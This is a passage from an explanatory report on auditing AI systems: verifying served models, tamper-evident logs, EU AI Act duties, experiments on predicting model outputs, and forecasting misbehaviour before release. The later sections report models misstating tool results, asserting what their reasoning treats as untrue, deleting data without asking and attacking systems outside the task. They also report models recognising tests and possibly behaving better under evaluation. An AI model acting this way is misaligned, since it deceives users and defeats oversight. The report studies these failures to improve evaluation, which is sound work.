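A test that tolerates noise also passes any substitution small enough to look like noise. In the example above, both "refund" and "reply" would pass, although the choice between them decides what happens to the customer's money. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest machines, and that only two or three alternatives were usually plausible at the other positions. A dishonest vendor therefore has little freedom over a long text, but needs only one near-tie to change a decision. Averaging across customers also hides a vendor who serves the promised model to nearly everyone and another model to one customer, unless the verifier tests that customer's answers separately.

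If the verifier has the same type of GPU and the same batch-invariant software as the vendor, she can rerun the request and require identical bits. Only one token is then acceptable at each position, so a single mismatch shows that something differed. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since an old driver or an unrecorded setting would also cause one. Vendors use many kinds of hardware and seldom disclose all their settings, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical tests.

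Choosing the threshold is also partly a judgement about what a customer should accept. One honest implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the others about as much as a server with an 8-bit cache. The researchers left it out of their main set of acceptable systems because including it would have let the 8-bit servers pass too.

If a test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a customer who checks 1,000 honest batches will wrongly accuse the vendor about ten times. She should repeat the test on fresh text before complaining, since an honest vendor fails two independent tests only about once in 10,000 tries.

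### Making a log credible

These checks take the prompt and the answer as given. In a dispute over the wrong refund, the customer may suspect that the shop changed its log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the second of three entries, h₂ and h₃ both change, so an auditor who kept the old h₃ will notice. But whoever controls the log can rewrite an entry and recompute its hash and every later one, and the new chain will be consistent. Git links its commits in the same way, so Springdrift, the agent that commits its memory every five minutes, has this weakness as long as its operator holds the only copy.

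The remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone outside the company, such as a timestamping service that signs it with the date. In practice, nobody can learn the customers' messages from the hash. After a deposit, nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without the auditor noticing, but a company that deposits a hash once an hour still has up to an hour to make changes unnoticed. Jia and colleagues suggest the same for training records, so that a thief can't claim to have published first. If the chain covers encrypted records, the company can erase a customer's data by destroying her key, and the chain stays intact.

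A timestamp proves that an entry existed at a certain time, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the refund assistant writes its own log, a bug or a malicious message can affect both the action and the record. A separate program that carries all calls to the model and the payment service should therefore write the log, and the assistant should have no permission to edit it.

Even a complete and unaltered log may not show who authorised an action. The log of the refund shows that the assistant called the payment service for £40. The permission might have come from a standing rule, from a manager who approved that refund, or from a sentence in the customer's message that the assistant mistook for an instruction. To distinguish these cases, the log has to record which person or rule gave the permission, what the permission covered, and whether it was still valid. A manager who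 approves a refund can sign a hash of the order and amount, so that nobody can reuse her approval for a different order or amount.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as one. Three articles set out the main duties:

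- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the same duty for the logs under its control.

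Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

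ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the EU has adopted it as a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The three articles require traceability, but they don't oblige anyone to keep the old weights, random draws or software versions needed to repeat a decision. They also don't require hash chains or outside timestamps. A lender could comply by logging each application, its score and the time, even if it had discarded the model that produced the score.

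## Measuring whether people can predict the system

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and cannot do. Logs can't provide this understanding, and the article gives no way to test for it. The operator of the refund assistant can't rely on her own sense of whether she understands it, because fluent explanations may make her feel that she does when she doesn't. Researchers therefore measure simulatability by asking people to guess a system's outputs on new inputs and counting the correct guesses.

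### The experiment and its baselines

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, divide such an experiment into three phases. For the refund assistant, they could look like this:

1. Participants read a description of the assistant's job, and perhaps a general account of how it decides.
2. They study past messages with the assistant's decisions. Half of the participants also get an explanation of each decision.
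3. They guess the assistant's decisions on new messages, without explanations.

An explanation in the third phase would give away the answer, since "the kettle arrived broken, so I paid" reveals that the assistant paid. In another version, called counterfactual simulation, a participant sees one message and the decision, then guesses what the assistant would do with an altered message. She can keep the explanation in front of her because it concerns the original message. Either way, the result is a difference between two groups or two rounds of guessing:

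gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose the assistant grants 80 per cent of requests. Someone who always guesses "refund" scores 80 per cent and has learned nothing about how it decides. Suppose also that the group without explanations scores 80 per cent and the group with them scores 84, each on 200 messages. The gain is 4 points, with a 95 per cent margin of

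1.96 √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.075

The true effect could therefore be anything from a 3.5-point loss to an 11.5-point gain, so the experiment gives no evidence that the explanations help. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point gain, the researcher would need about 1,440 guesses per group, and more if the guesses are not independent. If ten people make 20 guesses each, for example, two unusually good guessers can shift the total, so the real margin of error is wider.

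If a test has equal numbers of granted and refused requests, participants cannot score well by always giving the same answer. But they may still score well by assuming that the assistant decides correctly. If the assistant follows the shop's rules 95 per cent of the time, anyone who knows the rules can predict its decisions that often without knowing anything about its mistakes. *ConSim* therefore balances cases the system got right with cases it got wrong. This makes the test better at identifying who understands the system, but the score no longer measures how often an operator would predict correctly in normal use.

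Randomness in the assistant's decisions limits how well anyone can predict them. If repeated runs always give the same decision for half of the messages and split 80 to 20 for the rest, even someone who knows the odds for each message will be right only 90 per cent of the time on average. An experimenter can estimate this limit by running each test message many times.

A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

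normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example above this is 0.04/0.20, or 20 per cent. That looks like a stronger result than 4 points, but the margin of error also grows, to about 34 points either way.

### Early tests of explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people five kinds of explanation for the decisions of text and table classifiers and collected more than 2,000 guesses about what the classifiers would decide. They found clear gains in only two cases. LIME, which estimates how much each feature pushed a decision one way or the other, helped with tables, and showing people similar examples helped them guess the effect of altering an input. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it would help them.

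*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models that explain their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct. The researchers found that models' explanations often misled in this way, and that convincing explanations didn't help readers predict answers any better than unconvincing ones.

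They measured accuracy only for guessers who had the explanation, so their figures don't show how well people would have guessed without it. Mayne and colleagues also object to some of the altered questions. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the guesser has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and the explanation doesn't include that.

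### What people predicted

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. The volunteers guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers altered each of 50 questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or by adding a relevant fact.

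Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a net improvement of about 15 guesses in 700. Chance could easily produce a difference that small if more than about 60 guesses in total changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. An operator whose confidence rose that much would probably check the system less often, even though her predictions had improved little or not at all.

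The volunteers did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the original one, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Without explanations, they predicted only 36 per cent of these answers correctly. This is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so they had formed definite expectations that were often wrong. With explanations, they predicted 40 per cent correctly.

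The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it mentions the condition that the new question changes. One explanation said that certain programmes give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer correctly applied that condition to a question about whether lunch was guaranteed. Other explanations didn't mention the relevant condition, and some made predictions worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a right guess to a wrong one.

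In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design an emotional support chatbot by writing its instructions, and to predict on a scale of 0 to 10 how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to score higher on empathy, encouragement and honesty than it did, and lower on sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

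The scores came from the model's activations, not from what the chatbot wrote. For each trait, the researchers took the difference between the average activations of a small Llama model when it followed instructions to show the trait and when it followed instructions to show the opposite. This gave a direction b. A participant's instructions produced activations a at their last token, and the score was the length of a along that direction:

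s = a · b / ‖b‖

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the most extreme instructions they had generated scored 1 or −1. On that scale, a prediction of 8 out of 10 becomes 0.6. If the instructions scored 0.4, a participant who predicted 8 had overestimated the trait, although nobody had told her how strong an 8 should be. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse rating scale may have exaggerated the errors. For every trait, higher predictions tended to go with higher scores (the correlation for empathy was 0.68), so people had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more of it. The study is therefore better evidence that people misjudge the strength of a trait on this scale than that they can't anticipate a chatbot's behaviour.

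About half of the participants then saw a diagram of the scores before chatting. They had already made their predictions, so the study doesn't show whether the diagram would have improved those predictions. After the chat, these participants rated their ability to predict unintended behaviour no higher than the others did, but they reported more trust in the chatbot (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). This is weak evidence that the diagram increased trust, because the difference was the only one of ten comparisons to reach the usual threshold for significance, and trust rose by a similar amount in both groups during the session.

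### Language models as guessers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, and small details of presentation can affect the results. *ConSim* had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, do the guessing instead of people, and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method for about $7. The paper describes this as an approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth running.

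Mayne and colleagues ran the broadest test of self-explanations so far. They gave 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short profiles from seven datasets. A model might have to say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A guesser, one of five language models, then predicted the model's answer for another patient in the same dataset who differed in one or two features. Using real cases avoided the implausible profiles that can result when a program alters a patient's features.

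With 7,000 pairs of profiles, explanations from every model improved the guesses, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for only part of the remaining errors. Qwen3-32B's explanations produced a normalised gain of 35.6 per cent, whereas a guesser who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 77.8 per cent.

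To test whether the guessers had learned about the particular model or just about heart disease, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the best GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across the five families, 88 to 95 per cent of the gain remained. Most of the help therefore came from information that another capable model could also provide. The rest was small but appeared in every family, so a model's own explanation seems to contain some extra information.

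Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five guessers got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, compares explanations of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini guessed how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while an explanation written afterwards raised them by 3 to 4.5. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but quoting the single most influential word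 added almost nothing. Evidence that another model had rewritten in fluent prose added only about 2 points.

Reasoning written by one model also helped GPT-5-mini predict the others. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18, so about three-quarters of its benefit was not specific to Llama. Sometimes the reasoning nearly stated the answer. One test question asked when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning given to GPT-5-mini already said that the passage didn't mention such an office.

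### When the guesser ignores the explanation

A language model may predict another system's outputs well because it can do the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), using classifiers that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by opinion. A language model given only a description of the task and the category names still matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets.

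The test included equal numbers of texts that the classifier had sorted correctly and incorrectly, so a guesser that always gave the right category would have scored 50 per cent. To score 70 per cent, a guesser must match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct answer, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The two models may make similar mistakes, perhaps because both take a sarcastic review at face value.

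Adding explanations changed few of the guesses, and the quality of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The guesser scored 71.2 per cent with either method when the categories were dentist, physician and surgeon. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance.

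*ConSim* had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category a label stands for. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless explanation that said only, in effect, "Class 0 means surgeon". It beat all the real methods. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing on more of the system's errors and using several language models as guessers. One of the four they tried, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed the general pattern.

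They don't claim that guessers never use explanations. Subtracting a guesser's score without explanations also removes any advantage it gets from being able to do the task itself, so this shortcut alone can't produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues report. The shortcut can instead make a good explanation appear useless, because a guesser that already does the task well may ignore the explanation.

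### Why the studies disagree

The gains vary widely between studies, partly because the guessers differ:

| Study | Guesser | What it had to predict | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, self-explanations | 28 people | yes-or-no answers to altered questions | 2 points |
| the same study | language models | the same kind of answers | 15 to 32 points on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | language models | decisions about similar profiles | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
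| Hong and Roth, reasoning before the answer | language model | answers about the same passage | 18 to 24 points |
| the same study, explanation after the answer | language model | the same answers | 3 to 4.5 points |

In the January study, explanations helped language models far more than people. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring. The researchers report how often the language models made a guess, which suggests that the models could decline. If declining counted as an error, an explanation could raise a model's score just by making it guess more often. The weaker model, which presumably declined more often, also gained about twice as much as the stronger one. The language model's guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Operators therefore can't assume that explanations that help a language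 model will help them.

The results also depend on the task. An explanation that mentions a patient's age applies directly to the next patient, while an altered general-knowledge question may depend on a fact that the explanation never mentions. This could also explain why, on Wikipedia passages, reasoning written before the answer was much better than an explanation written afterwards, but was no better on the yes-or-no questions. A long chain of reasoning about a passage often repeats facts that answer the next question.

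Explanations taken from a model's activations have not yet helped to predict behaviour that arises naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising answers in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour changed. A language model then predicted which edits had mattered. Three tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions, even after the researchers tried other predictors and an overnight automatic search for better settings. Similar tools had helped to find unusual behaviour that researchers had trained into a model, where the tools could reveal a concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually in the text, and the difficulty is telling which of many details mattered. One of the tools stated a causal link for only 0.6 per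 cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also disagree with Mayne and colleagues about whether a model has special information about its own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage using written explanations from models without this training. Both results may be right, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only yes-or-no predictions after training.

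### Expectations formed from use

Most operators form their expectations of a system outside experiments, by seeing it handle some messages and inferring how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function: how seeing a right or wrong answer to one question changes a person's belief that the system will answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks and compared them with models' actual performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

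For example, suppose a correct refund decision saves the shop £2 of staff time and a wrong one costs £40. The operator should use an assistant only for messages it gets right at least 40/42 of the time (about 95 per cent). Assistant A is right on 90 per cent of 1,000 messages, and its mistakes follow no pattern she can see. It answers some difficult questions so well that she trusts it with every message, and the shop loses 100 × £40 − 900 × £2 = £2,200.

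Assistant B is right only 80 per cent of the time, but it fails mainly on messages that look difficult. She gives it the 600 messages that look easy, and it gets 594 of them right. The shop gains 594 × £2 − 6 × £40 = £948. B is more useful despite its lower accuracy, because she can tell which messages it will tend to get wrong.

People expect a system that solves hard problems to solve easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models made fewer mistakes on questions that people found easier, but there was no level of difficulty at which they could be trusted to be correct. The newer models in the study declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions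 they considered easy.

Both studies used models no newer than GPT-4, so their error rates don't apply to the systems of 2026. But the same kind of mismatch still occurs in newer models. Karvonen and colleagues found an example when they asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, to explain a short program. The program contained a function with two inputs, called "max" and "min", that returned a random whole number. For the inputs 10 and 2, Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, when the result could be as high as 11. This mistake occurred in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

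A programmer who had seen Gemma correctly explain the version with "a" and "b" would have good reason to trust it with the other version, since the names don't affect what the program does. The researchers found thousands of surprising behaviours and their apparent causes. Such cases are therefore easy to find, but we can't tell from this how common they are, because the researchers were deliberately looking for surprises. They also used a language model to judge what counted as surprising, so some of these behaviours might not surprise an experienced user.

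The operator of the refund assistant can easily test how well she predicts its decisions. For a few weeks, she could write down her guess before opening each decision and note whether the message looked easy. If she is wrong about 1 in 20 of the easy-looking messages, she should check even those. She can also use the record to see which kinds of message she misjudges.

### Questions to ask about a claim of understanding

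Suppose a vendor says that its explanations allow a shop's staff to understand the refund assistant. The operator can ask:

- **Who made the guesses?** Results from a language model, or from the vendor's own engineers, may not apply to shop staff.
- **Did they guess before seeing the decision?** High ratings for trust, confidence or helpfulness don't show that anyone can predict the assistant.
- **What would a simple strategy score?** The vendor should give the score for always guessing the most common decision, and for always guessing the decision that the shop's rules require.
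- **How much did the explanations add?** The answer needs a comparison without explanations, and a margin of error that takes account of the number of people as well as the number of guesses.
- **Would another model's explanation have helped as much?** If so, staff may have learned about refunds in general and little about this assistant.
- **Did any explanation give away the answer?** Someone should read the explanations beside the test questions to check.
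- **How often does the assistant repeat its own decision?** Nobody can reliably guess a decision that changes from run to run.
- **Which version did they test?** An update can make correct expectations wrong.
- **How many of the harmful decisions did they foresee?** If 1 message in 200 leads to a wrong refund, someone who never expects one is right 99.5 per cent of the time and foresees none of them. A test on 200 ordinary messages would contain only about one such case, so the vendor has to include more of them on purpose.

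## Forecasting behaviour before release

An operator who has counted an AI system's wrong refunds for a year can forecast how many to expect, even if she can't predict which messages will cause them. Before release nobody has such a count, so the developer has to estimate the rate from tests, which may show no failures.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 test messages without a wrong refund. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

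(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a system fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees none can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

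At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, an assistant that handles a million messages a day could produce 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure.

The rule requires independent runs. If the tester sent 30 messages 100 times each, she has sampled only 30 situations, and nearly 10 per cent of real messages could be of a kind that always fails. She also needs a grader that detects every failure, because one that misses half of them doubles the limit to 0.2 per cent.

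Above all, the test messages must resemble real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of customers write about parcels lost in the post, and the assistant wrongly refunds half of them. If the test set contains no such messages, the test will show no wrong refunds however large it is, but a million real messages will produce 5,000, five times the supposed limit.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test that finds no failures does not distinguish a message that could never cause one from a message that had a 2 per cent chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each message's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small sample of messages to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

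They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a 0.03 per cent chance of failing, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8 per cent chance. The values of −ln p are about 8 and 4, so they halve with each tenfold increase in messages. The line therefore predicts values of 2 for 10,000 messages and 1 for 100,000, or chances of 14 and 37 per cent. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 messages once would most likely see no failure, even though a service that handles 100,000 should expect to receive one that fails more than a third of the time.

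In the main experiments, a language model wrote requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance would prefer forecasts that are more often too high than too low.

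These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. Their forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases. They also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with 100,000 different standing prompts. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action.

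The method depends on just ten messages, so one unusual message can shift the forecast a lot. The line may also not yet be straight in a small sample. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew both sets of messages from the same source, but in real use attackers adapt to the model and customers find new uses for it. If the sample contains no messages about lost parcels, extending the line won't reveal a problem with them.

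Estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling instead from a version of the model whose activations have been altered so that it misbehaves more often. The tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one, then averages over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. If half the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 10,000 times less probable under the real model, the estimate is 0.5/10,000, or 1 in 20,000. The weights correct for sampling from the altered model in the same way that the inverse-propensity estimate corrects for logged choices. The estimate becomes unreliable if the real model fails in ways that the altered model rarely does.

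### Forecasts from past conversations

A developer with an older model already in use has a large supply of realistic test messages. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described production evaluations, in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, then compared such forecasts with what happened after release. The procedure is as follows:

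1. Pick a user's message at random from recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another language model check the answer for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and search separately for new kinds.
4. Use the share of bad answers as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real answers.

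This method generates only one continuation of each conversation, whereas resampling from a single point generates many. It therefore estimates an average rate across conversations and does not forecast behaviour in a particular one.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers registered them before release, improved their software afterwards, and registered new ones before looking at the results. Here are some of those forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers:

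| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

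OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted it in 7.

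The researchers had also predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same, but the results did not support this. The forecasts were closer to the actual rate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average under the preregistered scoring rule. They were closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, which is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. A developer should therefore publish the old rate beside the forecast, so that readers can see how much the simulation adds.

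The worst forecast, for the disguised calculator, was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use, so any difference from its real answers had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users wrote. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, probably because it ran the model through different software from the live service. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

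Agents are harder to simulate because their answers depend on files, databases and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased agent shouldn't have access to live systems. The researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent when the simulator lacked these aids. Since the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, another judge might do better.

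Developers can also use the method to compare two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra took 34 actions that a monitor flagged as serious, such as deleting data without asking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 73 such actions. Faults in the simulation affect both models, so the ratio of the two rates is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

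Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still low enough to distinguish common from rare misbehaviour.

Past conversations don't include uses that begin only once the new model is available, and a sample of a million will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The simulation also covers only one answer at a time, so it can miss problems that develop over a long conversation. The shop's operator could apply the same method to a few thousand old messages, with a test copy of the payment system, but a sample that small would reveal only her assistant's more common mistakes.

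### When a model recognises a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model working on a task may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

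Using past conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Some clues may remain, because the new model continues text that another model wrote. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with a different model hardly changed this.

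Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original runs. OpenAI reports that when it left out tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This check addresses only awareness that the models put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use in their internal activations.

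If a model recognises that it is being tested, a forecast based on the test can understate its failure rate. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises 9.6 per cent of test runs, the true failure rate is about 1.1 times the measured rate, and if it recognises half of them, the true rate is twice the measured rate. These corrections are modest, but they assume that the model is no more likely to recognise a test in situations where it would misbehave than in others. If it recognised nearly all the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, the measured rate could be close to zero whatever the true rate.

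Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess another model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

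Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such statements changed how often models took covert actions. The effect may depend on the model and the task, so testers can't assume that either result applies to the model they are testing.

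Tests can also overstate how recklessly a model will behave after release, since it may act more recklessly if it concludes that nothing is real. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions.

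### Predicting success on a single task

The methods described so far forecast rates, whereas an assessor is a separate model that estimates, before the main system runs, how likely that system is to succeed on a particular task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as part of research that they and others call predictable AI. Developers train an assessor on the main system's results on tasks that were not in that system's training data.

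To build an assessor for the refund assistant, the operator would need a few thousand past messages, each labelled with whether the decision was right. The assessor would learn which features of a message are associated with mistakes, and the shop could send the riskiest messages to a person. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work in which a small model identified almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger one ran.

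The assessor's usefulness also depends on how many good answers it rejects. Suppose the assistant would get 100 of 1,000 messages wrong, and the assessor sends 150 messages to a person, including 48 of those 100 and 102 that the assistant would have answered correctly. The assistant then makes 52 mistakes in the remaining 850 messages, so its error rate falls from 10 to 6.1 per cent. Choosing 150 messages at random would catch only about 15 mistakes and leave the rate at about 10 per cent.

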